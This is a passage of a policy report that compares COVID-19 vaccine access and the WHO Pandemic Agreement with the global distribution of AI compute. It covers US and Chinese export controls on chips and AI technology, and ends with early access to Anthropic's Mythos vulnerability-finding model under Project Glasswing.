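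Faster vaccination and greater capacity could also have saved lives, according to the most recent modelling. In their brief for the United Nations University, Madani and ten co-authors, including Watson, report that starting vaccination 100 days after scientists sequenced the virus could have prevented over 8 million more deaths by the end of 2021. Lower-middle-income countries would have gained the most. Spending more on factories and health systems could have saved roughly another 3 million people.

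The first figure describes a goal for a future pandemic more than a mistake in this one. A hundred days after the virus was sequenced, in April 2020, no vaccine had entered final-stage trials, and vaccination was still about eight months away. Governments could have acted on the second figure, since economists were already urging them in 2020 to pay for factories.

The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but 3 million is more than twice what Moore and colleagues estimated for sharing the existing supply with behaviour unchanged. Extra capacity is also politically easier for rich governments to support, because they don't have to give up their own doses. But it does not guarantee access, as India showed when it halted the Serum Institute's exports.

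## New pandemic rules and whether they would bind states

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The Agreement deals with almost everything that went wrong for COVAX, including secret purchase contracts and donated doses close to expiry. But in December 2026 it still bound no government. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, and nine rounds of talks had not produced one.

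### What the Agreement asks of governments

The table sets the main failures of 2020 and 2021 beside the Agreement's wording, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces.

| What went wrong | What the Agreement says |
|---|---|
| Governments kept contracts secret | Each party "shall endeavour, as appropriate" to publish the relevant terms |
| Rich buyers reserved most of the early supply | Each party "shall consider" setting aside part of its purchases for countries in difficulty |
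| Some buyers ended up with far more than they needed | Each party "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its expected needs |
| Producers restricted exports | Parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary |
| Donors earmarked doses or gave them close to expiry, without syringes | "Whenever possible and appropriate", each party shall endeavour to avoid this |
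| Developers kept their technology to themselves | Each party shall promote or encourage transfers "as mutually agreed" |
| Money came late | A financial mechanism shall "contribute to" making money available from "day zero" |

Few of these clauses would have changed what governments did in 2021. Canada could still have placed all its orders, because the rule on stockpiles covers stocks rather than orders and applies only during a declared pandemic emergency. India could have defended its export halt as temporary and proportionate, at least in April and May, but could hardly have called it transparent. The EU's licensing scheme already met most of the tests for trade measures, and the US government could have argued that its priority orders were not trade measures.

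The clause on donations is more promising, though its wording is just as weak. Donors had little to gain from sending vaccine without syringes, so a clear standard might be enough to change their habits.

The duty on research funding is firmer. Each government must adopt policies on attaching access conditions to its grants and contracts for developing pandemic products, although it may adapt those policies to domestic circumstances. The conditions may include affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Governments have the most influence over a company while they are paying for its research, and in 2020 they mostly used that influence to get doses for themselves.

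The Agreement has no penalties. A future body will review how governments carry it out, but that body must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the governments involved agree. Once the Agreement has been in effect for a government for two years, that government can give notice to leave.

### A fixed share of production

The strongest promise requires each participating manufacturer to give WHO rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. The company must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for its circumstances. WHO then distributes the products according to risk and need. The company's duty rests on a legally binding contract.

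This would fix the queue problem by giving WHO doses before earlier orders were filled. In the earlier example, a factory made 100 million doses a month and had orders for 600 million, so a new customer waited until month seven. With a 20 per cent share, WHO would get 20 million doses a month from the first month. The earlier buyers would get the other 80 million, so their orders would take seven and a half months to fill instead of six.

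A 20 per cent share of the doses the Serum Institute made during India's export halt would have been at least 120 million, more than COVAX's shortfall.

COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute, but the Indian government still stopped the shipments. A contract between WHO and a company does not bind the government of the country where the company's factory is. Under the Agreement, the annex should help vaccine exports, but governments are not prohibited from restricting them. In the United States, a priority order under the Defense Production Act would also override a contract with WHO.

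The guarantee is also narrower than some accounts suggest. In the Agreement's text, the percentages apply only to a pandemic emergency. For lesser emergencies, the annex has to include "options" for access, which negotiators have yet to settle. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026) nevertheless reports that the 10 per cent donation also applies to "public health emergencies of international concern", a lower level of alarm that WHO has declared more often.

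### The dispute over the annex

The annex would create the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system, or PABS. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting products. Indonesia demanded a similar bargain in 2007, when it withheld its bird flu samples.

The African countries want a "federated" system, in which countries or regions keep control of the material and data. A manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. Sassmannshausen and Cullinan report that more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other producers. The EU prefers a "hybrid" system with open databases and several routes to access.

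Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks asked for standard contracts. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, objected to this "transactional approach" and complained that an ideological dispute was holding up the whole Agreement. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

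The developing countries have good reason to insist. They shared samples and data during COVID-19 and then waited longest for vaccines, and the Agreement itself calls for binding contracts with manufacturers. But their bargaining power depends on controlling information that is easy to copy. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence, and developers could design vaccines from it without a physical sample. In the next pandemic, a manufacturer might not need to sign anything if even one laboratory published the sequence, while scientists could lose weeks when delay would do the most harm if every laboratory withheld it.

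Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, answered this objection when the ninth round opened in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). It argued that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Countries probably would share faster, but that does not explain why a company that already has the sequence would join. Governments could give companies a reason, for instance by making participation a condition of research grants or purchase contracts.

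### Where ratification stands

Negotiators had meant to finish the annex by May 2026. That month the World Health Assembly gave them another year, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. After the eighth round in September, negotiators still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover, what laboratories and databases would have to do, and how an advisory group would report, as Ramakrishnan (2026) describes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

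The ninth round ended on 13 November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said the talks had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators planned further rounds for January, February and March.

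Even if governments agreed on the annex, that would only open the Agreement for signature. The Agreement takes effect 30 days after 60 governments or regional organizations have ratified it. The parties then have up to a year to hold their first meeting, where they must decide how a new WHO-led supply network will work. They also have up to a year to set the terms of the financial mechanism. A pandemic in 2027 would almost certainly arrive before any of this was ready.

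The United States is the most important absentee. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to leave WHO and to stop negotiating the Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports that the United States took no part in the adoption vote. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health scholar at Georgetown University, told CIDRAP that the US absence had a possible "silver lining" and might be the best case if other countries could come together (*World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

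He may be right about the negotiations, since the United States could have weakened the text further and then stayed out. But its absence is a serious loss for vaccine supply, because Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax are all American companies. They could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have made no promise to let the doses leave the country. The Agreement is open to all states, so a later administration could join without first returning to WHO.

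### The amended health regulations

Governments have had more success with the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. At the 2024 Assembly, WHO's members adopted amendments that strengthened the detection of outbreaks and improved access to finance and medical products, according to The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026). The amendments also created the financial mechanism that the Agreement would use and the category of "pandemic emergency", which would trigger the 20 per cent share.

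The amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline, so they took effect in September 2025 without the 60 ratifications that the Pandemic Agreement needs. The United States rejected them in July 2025. This procedure makes it easy to bind countries, but it doesn't strengthen their duties. Under the amended rules, WHO must work to remove barriers to getting medical products, and governments must help one another only as far as their laws and resources allow, so a government could keep its vaccine at home and still comply.

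### Ready money, mpox and Ebola

Gavi set up the First Response Fund in 2024 without waiting for a treaty. It has about $500 million that Gavi can spend as soon as an emergency starts. The fund is far smaller than the AMC was, but it lets Gavi sign its first contracts without waiting for donors, which COVAX could not do.

Its first test was mpox, which WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August 2024 as a new strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention wanted 10 million doses of vaccine, and several rich countries already had stocks. The first shipment, nearly 100,000 doses from the EU, reached Kinshasa on 5 September. The country had about 265,000 doses when it began vaccinating a month later. By November, donors and manufacturers had promised several million doses, but WHO and its partners had allocated only about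 900,000, among nine countries.

Gavi used the fund to order 500,000 of these doses, but only in mid-September, days after WHO approved the vaccine, so money was not the main obstacle. Mpox had been spreading in the country for more than a year, and regulators could have reviewed the vaccine sooner. The first deliveries came from other countries' stocks, so although the response was much faster than the one in 2009, in its first months it still depended on what donors chose to give.

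The fund faced a different problem in 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. WHO (2026) reported that in August the government requested doses from a standing international stockpile of Ervebo, a vaccine against another type of Ebola. Gavi put up $7 million to send the country 70,000 doses. A stockpile like this lets countries avoid the queue, because somebody has bought the doses before an outbreak begins. But nobody can stockpile a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, such as one against an unknown virus.

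Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes a combination of "push" and "pull" funding for Bundibugyo that CEPI and Gavi announced in June. On 24 November Gavi agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine that the Serum Institute was developing with Oxford University, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026). The purchase depends on successful trials, regulatory approval and a recommendation to use the vaccine. Rich governments placed early, conditional orders like this in 2020, when COVAX mostly could not.

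The Ebola deal shows that Gavi can now act early, but it is an easier case than a pandemic. Companies neglect Bundibugyo because the people at risk are few and poor, so without a guaranteed buyer there might be no vaccine. Gavi also didn't have to outbid the United States or the EU. It has again relied on a single company in India, which is reasonable when India has little reason to keep the doses. In a pandemic, India might keep them, which is what stopped COVAX's shipments in 2021.

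### Whether money and contracts are enough

People who study COVAX disagree about what to fix first. The Center for Global Development and others who emphasize finance think its basic design was sound but it started too late. In their view, a joint buyer with cash on the first day and contracts drafted in advance could order when rich governments do. They can point to the Ebola deal and to Agarwal and Reed's finding that late signing accounted for much of the delay in poorer countries.

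Critics of this view argue that COVAX failed because it relied on a norm of sharing that had no legal force, and that leaders under pressure from voters were always going to serve their own people first. One example is the COV-Access Agreement, which Britain promoted in 2020 as an unprecedented global commitment to equal access. Twenty countries signed it, nearly all of them rich. It didn't define fair access, set any firm obligation or give WHO control over any doses. More money would have made COVAX a better customer, these critics argue, but the governments that hosted the factories would still have received doses first.

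These critics would therefore require countries to share vaccine recipes instead of doses. Leaders can share a recipe without making their own voters wait, as they must when they give away scarce doses. If Africa, Asia and Latin America could each make the vaccine, every region could put itself first and most people would still get it. The main opponent would be the drug industry, a narrower interest than a whole electorate. The critics cite HIV, where treatment spread after companies in poorer countries began making the drugs under licence and prices fell by 99 per cent.

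The evidence supports their view that voluntary sharing is weak. It is less clear that their alternative was available in 2021, or that it would work as they expect.

### The patent waiver and the limits of know-how

The critics' best-known proposal was the waiver that India and South Africa submitted to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2020. WTO members must protect patents and some other intellectual property. The waiver would have temporarily suspended these duties for COVID-19 products. A government could then have let local factories make a vaccine without its owner's permission, and would not have faced a trade complaint for doing so. The waiver would have changed nothing in countries that did not use it.

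Existing rules allowed a government to license a patent without the owner's consent. But the procedure for exporting medicines to countries that can't make their own was so cumbersome that only one pair of countries, Canada and Rwanda, had ever completed it.

More than 100 countries came to support the waiver. But the WTO decides by consensus, so a few members with large drug industries could block it. The Biden administration dropped US opposition in May 2021, and the EU then put forward its own proposal. In June 2022, when vaccines were already plentiful, the WTO adopted a much narrower decision that made it easier for developing countries to produce and export patented COVID-19 vaccines.

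Drug companies and several rich governments objected that patents were not the real obstacle. A patent describes an invention, but a factory also needs the right cells or materials, tested procedures, experienced staff and data that will satisfy regulators. Moderna's promise in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic partly tested this argument. No other manufacturer brought a copy of Moderna's vaccine to market in 2021.

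Supporters accepted that producers would still need know-how, but argued that no company would invest in acquiring it under the threat of a lawsuit. South Africa's experience supports both sides. In 2021 WHO and the South African government set up a centre to develop messenger RNA vaccines, with two local companies and a group of universities. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to share their methods. Early in 2022 one of the local companies, Afrigen, announced that it had made its own version of Moderna's vaccine from public information. Outsiders could evidently develop the know-how themselves, but a laboratory batch took months and a licensed vaccine was still years away.

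A waiver alone would therefore probably have added little to vaccine supply in 2021. But if know-how was the real limit, the case for making companies share it is stronger. In May 2020, WHO launched a pool for sharing technology voluntarily, with the support of 30 countries. No G7 country joined, and by the end of 2021 no major company had licensed a vaccine through it. Rich governments had stronger tools, such as conditions on research money, but chose not to use them to make companies share know-how.

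The Pandemic Agreement leaves technology transfer voluntary. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), this was the last point in dispute, and negotiators worked for more than 24 hours at the end while some countries held out for stronger duties. They settled on the phrase "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so a company could refuse to share its methods without breaking any rule.

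### Factories in more places

Support for African manufacturing has gone further than the legal reforms. In 2024 Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which offers up to $1.2 billion over ten years. It pays manufacturers when WHO approves a vaccine they make in Africa, and again for doses they sell through the large international tenders. The Pandemic Agreement also calls on governments to support plants in developing countries and encourage long-term contracts with those plants.

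Long-term contracts matter because a vaccine factory needs income between pandemics to stay open. The South African company Aspen obtained a licence in 2022 to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand, but received no orders. Demand had fallen, and the international buyers that might have ordered from Aspen had enough vaccine from other suppliers.

Aspen's experience also shows that a local factory does not guarantee local supply. In 2021 the company was putting Johnson & Johnson's vaccine into vials in South Africa, and millions of those doses went to Europe and North America while African orders waited. Johnson & Johnson owned the vaccine and decided where the doses went. To control the output, a government needs rights to the vaccine or a contract that puts its own region first.

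Even with such rights, the critics' own reasoning is a problem for their proposal. If every government serves its own voters first, South Africa would presumably vaccinate South Africans before exporting to Chad or Comoros, just as India put Indians first. Most African countries will not have a vaccine factory of their own. They would need an agreement with the African countries that do, and that agreement would have to withstand the same political pressure as a global one. It might be more likely to hold, because neighbours trade and travel together and the African Union already bought vaccine jointly in 2021. The EU's member states shared the vaccine they bought, but they had far more money and many more factories.

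## Compute: who holds it and whether states are hoarding it

The fear is that AI will closely follow the vaccine story, with governments treating compute as a security asset, rich states and their companies reserving most of the supply, and export restrictions leaving other countries short. Confirming this would require evidence that rich states or their companies are keeping compute from buyers who could otherwise have had it. Unequal distribution alone would not be enough, because rich countries have more of most things.

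### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the US share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. The US share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

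The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so its share of compute is about 18 times its share of population. In January 2021, high-income countries' share of vaccine orders was less than four times their share of population. But American data centres also serve customers abroad, whereas Canada, for example, ordered doses for Canadians.

Published building plans suggest that the American share will stay high. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures data centres by their power capacity and finds that the United States had 67 per cent of AI-oriented capacity in 2024. Disclosed plans would raise that to 73 per cent by 2030. China has only 2.5 of the world's 48.5 gigawatts in the forecast, probably because Chinese companies disclose so little.

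In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) divided countries by what they can do with the compute on their territory. In October 2023, they recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent at each site of six large cloud companies. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to training AI models. Those in the "Compute South" have only older chips, better suited to running models that others have trained. A "Compute Desert" has no AI chips in the public cloud.

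Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the exercise with nine companies that have about 70 per cent of the world market. They found AI compute in 33 countries, of which 24 could train models and nine could only run them, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. More than 150 countries have no AI compute, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

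This method overstates what some of the "North" can do. A country qualifies if a single site offers suitable chips, however few, and the 2023 count accepted the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Nobody could train a frontier model on a few A100s. The method also leaves out Google's own AI chips and the clusters that companies build for their own use.

Hosting a data centre also gives a country only one kind of control. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a data centre's location from the nationality of the companies that own it and that designed its chips, and a country can do well on one measure and badly on another. The ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organizations use for AI work, so most host countries depend on a foreign owner.

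### Why rich allies have so little

Hoarding by the United States does not seem to explain the gap, because many of its allies are also poorly supplied, even though they have money and Washington has little reason to refuse them. Only 17 of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had AI chips in the public cloud in 2023. Norway, Finland and Spain had none, while Peru and Indonesia had some.

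Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, find no large AI cluster publicly known in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Together, all the major data centres reported in Europe appear to contain less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build faster, so they have some reason to stress how far behind the allies are. In their financial model, the speed at which a data centre can get electricity matters most, and export rules play no part in their explanation. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Germany has the longest delays and comes last in their ranking.

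Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted that export controls could not explain why countries other than China had mostly older chips. They suggest that new chips take time to spread from Nvidia's home market, and that early demand in the United States led cloud companies to start building there and continue.

The poorest countries have more basic problems. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), written for a research group in Abu Dhabi, lists unreliable electricity, poor connections, and a lack of technicians and capital. According to the World Bank, low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres. More vaccine would have helped Chad in 2021 even with weak clinics, but AI chips would be of little use there without reliable power.

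### Companies at the front of the queue

Early ordering is the clearest parallel with the vaccine story, although the buyers are now mostly companies. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that will draw six gigawatts of power, with deliveries spread over several years. The same month it signed letters of intent for memory chips with Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 Microsoft had agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island. Firm orders hold a place in the queue, as advance purchase agreements did for vaccines, so a university or small country that orders later has to wait.

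Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on compute in 2026 at about $670 billion. India's national compute programme has a budget of $1.25 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of that. Among states, the main exceptions are the Gulf governments, some of which Ereli counts among the largest single buyers of AI infrastructure.

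The companies buying AI chips have different motives from the governments that bought vaccine. Canada ordered doses to protect Canadians and had no wish to sell them, whereas Amazon buys chips largely to rent them out and can earn as much from a foreign customer as from an American one. Amazon also risks less by ordering too many, because it can rent out spare chips, while Canada's spare doses expired. Epoch AI notes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, which leaves a good deal for everybody else. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Other customers could then find rented compute scarce or expensive.

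Private ownership also does little to stop a government from restricting foreign access. India stopped the Serum Institute, a private company, from exporting COVID-19 vaccines, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models.

McAdams's distinction between grabbing vaccines and growing them also applies to AI chips, whose supply has grown a great deal. Total computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

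Growth this fast can give every country more compute even as the American share rises. Suppose 100 units are sold in one year, and buyers outside the United States get 28 of them. If sales grow to 250 units the next year and those buyers' share falls to 22 per cent, they get 55 units, nearly twice as many.

Some buyers still have to wait for chips. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Stanford HAI (2026) points out that almost all of the computing power behind leading models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. When that manufacturer is at full capacity, one customer's order delays another's. Over several years, however, big orders have probably created far more compute than they have taken from anyone. The case is weaker for the vaccine orders of 2020, because a pandemic gives factories much less time to respond.

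### American chip rules from 2025 to late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls to the whole world and came as close as any government has to rationing compute by country. The rule would have let close allies buy freely and adversaries buy almost nothing. Most countries were in between and would have needed licences, with a cap on how much compute each could import.

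The rule was never enforced. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. In securitization theory's terms, the previous administration had presented foreign access to compute as a threat, but much of its audience had not accepted the claim, at least for friendly countries.

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one government at a time. That same month the president toured the Gulf and announced AI deals worth billions of dollars, including chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Ereli reports that the deals linked chip access to investment, security guarantees and political alignment. China and India used vaccines in much the same way in early 2021, and in both cases countries with little to offer were at a disadvantage.

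A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the Commerce Department, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. The announcement, from BIS (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" and says that the rule will stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The public can comment until January, but only on a rule already in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main changes:

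- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Sales to American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.
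- The rule formally removes most of the January 2025 rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of some AI models.

The new rule defines "significant" using total processing performance, a Commerce Department rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. The rule applies above a total of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, counted across all the data centres that an operator runs as a linked system. That is a small fraction of what a company needs to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers much more ordinary uses.

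Until November, a Chinese company could generally rent abroad the chips it could not import, as Epoch AI noted in April. Under a new rule, data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

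The restrictions have held China back. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

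But the US chip restrictions have a different purpose from India's halt on vaccine exports in 2021. India kept doses because Indians needed them, not to deprive countries such as Nigeria. The United States restricts chips because it wants China to have fewer of them, whether or not American companies are short. Denying chips to China has its own dangers, but it gives Washington no reason to keep them from countries such as Kenya, and BIS says it wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

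The five newly restricted countries are the hardest case for that distinction. They are not rivals of the United States, and companies there may lose access because of what others might do with the chips. Officials have some evidence for this concern, at least in Malaysia. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Even so, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Brazil, South America's only host of public AI compute in the 2025 count. Brazilian customers can still rent chips in Brazil, but American companies will own a larger share of them.

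How much harm the licences do will depend on how often officials refuse them. The EU's vaccine licensing scheme looked alarming at first but blocked only one shipment. The American rule was two weeks old in early December 2026, so it was too early to know how much harm it would do.

A rule that made chip companies supply American customers before foreign ones would be closer to vaccine nationalism. Priority orders did this for vaccine ingredients, and Leicht thought it possible for AI models. The main changes of November 2026 do not include such a rule for chips.

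### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

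On paper this is milder than the American rules. It could still matter a great deal to poorer countries, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run. Countries that cannot train models depend on those companies somewhat as COVAX depended on the Serum Institute. China cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but even with a simpler licensing process, it could refuse a licence for the next one.

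### How vaccines and compute differ

| Feature | COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 | AI compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main early buyers | Governments | Companies, above all five American ones |
| Where it is made | About a dozen countries and the EU | Almost all advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| Usual reason for restricting exports | Shortage at home | Keeping chips from a rival |
| Reach of the restrictions | Goods leaving the country's own territory | American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology |
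| Use | Once, by one person | For years, by many people |
| Access from abroad | Only by shipping doses | By renting over the internet |
| Limit to demand | A few doses a person | None so far |
| Whether the supplier can take it back | Not after the injection | Yes, if the user rents |

Some of these differences make compute easier to share. A chip in Virginia can process a question from Nairobi in seconds, and the World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders". People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), although most of those countries have no AI chips in the public cloud. Vaccines, by contrast, had to reach a clinic before they could protect anyone. Chips also last, so companies can sell older ones when they buy replacements. Older chips use more electricity for the same work but can still run models.

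But renting compute carries a risk that vaccines did not. Once a nurse in Ghana had her injection, no foreign government could undo it, whereas a hospital that relies on rented compute can lose it overnight. The loss may be worse if the hospital has stopped doing the work any other way. Ereli borrows the idea of a "chokepoint" from political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use it for hubs from which a state can cut off its opponents, such as the international bank messaging system. The November rule turns rented compute into such a chokepoint for Chinese companies. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) adds that legal authority over the chips belongs to the countries where they are located, not to the countries that rent them.

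The most troubling difference is that demand for compute has no ceiling. Rich countries had a surplus of vaccine by 2022 because they had vaccinated nearly everyone who wanted it. A similar surplus of compute may take a very long time to appear. Capacity has more than tripled each year and companies still want more, since they can always train a larger model or run an existing one for longer on a problem. A bust in AI investment could leave data centres idle, but rich countries would still have uses for them.

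On the other hand, compute has no deadline like the one the pandemic set for vaccines. Compute that arrives a year late is still useful, unless a rival or an attacker has used that year to gain something the latecomer cannot recover.

### Whether the gap matters less than it seems

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI through chips because hardware is physical and few companies make it, but it lists better algorithms among the limits of that approach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,700 a year from now and fewer than 300 in two years. A country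 with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about two and a half years, if it knew the improved methods.

That last condition is hard to meet, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Efficiency gains also help the leader as much as anyone. If everyone gets six times as much from each chip, a country with a hundredth of the leader's compute still has a hundredth. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies find better algorithms through that research.

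Open-weight models offer a shorter route to AI access, since somebody else has already paid for the training, though the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that people can run compressed versions on ordinary computers, without relying on a cloud company that could cut them off. But the largest open-weight models need far more than a laptop, and data centres in most countries lack the chips for advanced use. A ministry might run a good model for its own staff, but it would still have to rent computing power to serve a whole population.

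A delay of months would be a much better result than poor countries got with HIV drugs, and for many purposes it would hardly matter, because a model that could help a doctor or a teacher last spring can still do so now. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, advises indebted governments to put existing AI to productive use instead of spending heavily on industrial policy, which seems right for most of them. Ereli cites UN figures showing that about 5 per cent of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones. Cheap models will not close that gap while people lack electricity and internet connections.

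The argument is weaker wherever one side's gain is another's loss. A country that wants AI for its schools cares about how good its model is, but a country defending its banks and power stations also cares about which models its attackers have. A model that finds software flaws may be much less useful to a defender who gets it six months after an attacker does.

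## Access to frontier models and safety tools after the June 2026 US order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic, it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals or hostile governments could have used it to break into computers, so the company did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before anyone else built an equivalent.

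### Project Glasswing

The scheme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About 40 other organizations also got access. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

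The technology news site The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments also demanded access to Mythos after learning that the model had found flaws in systems their banks relied on. No European institution could see the findings. European Commission officials planned to ask for access in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

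They had some leverage, because the EU's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That weekend Anthropic agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

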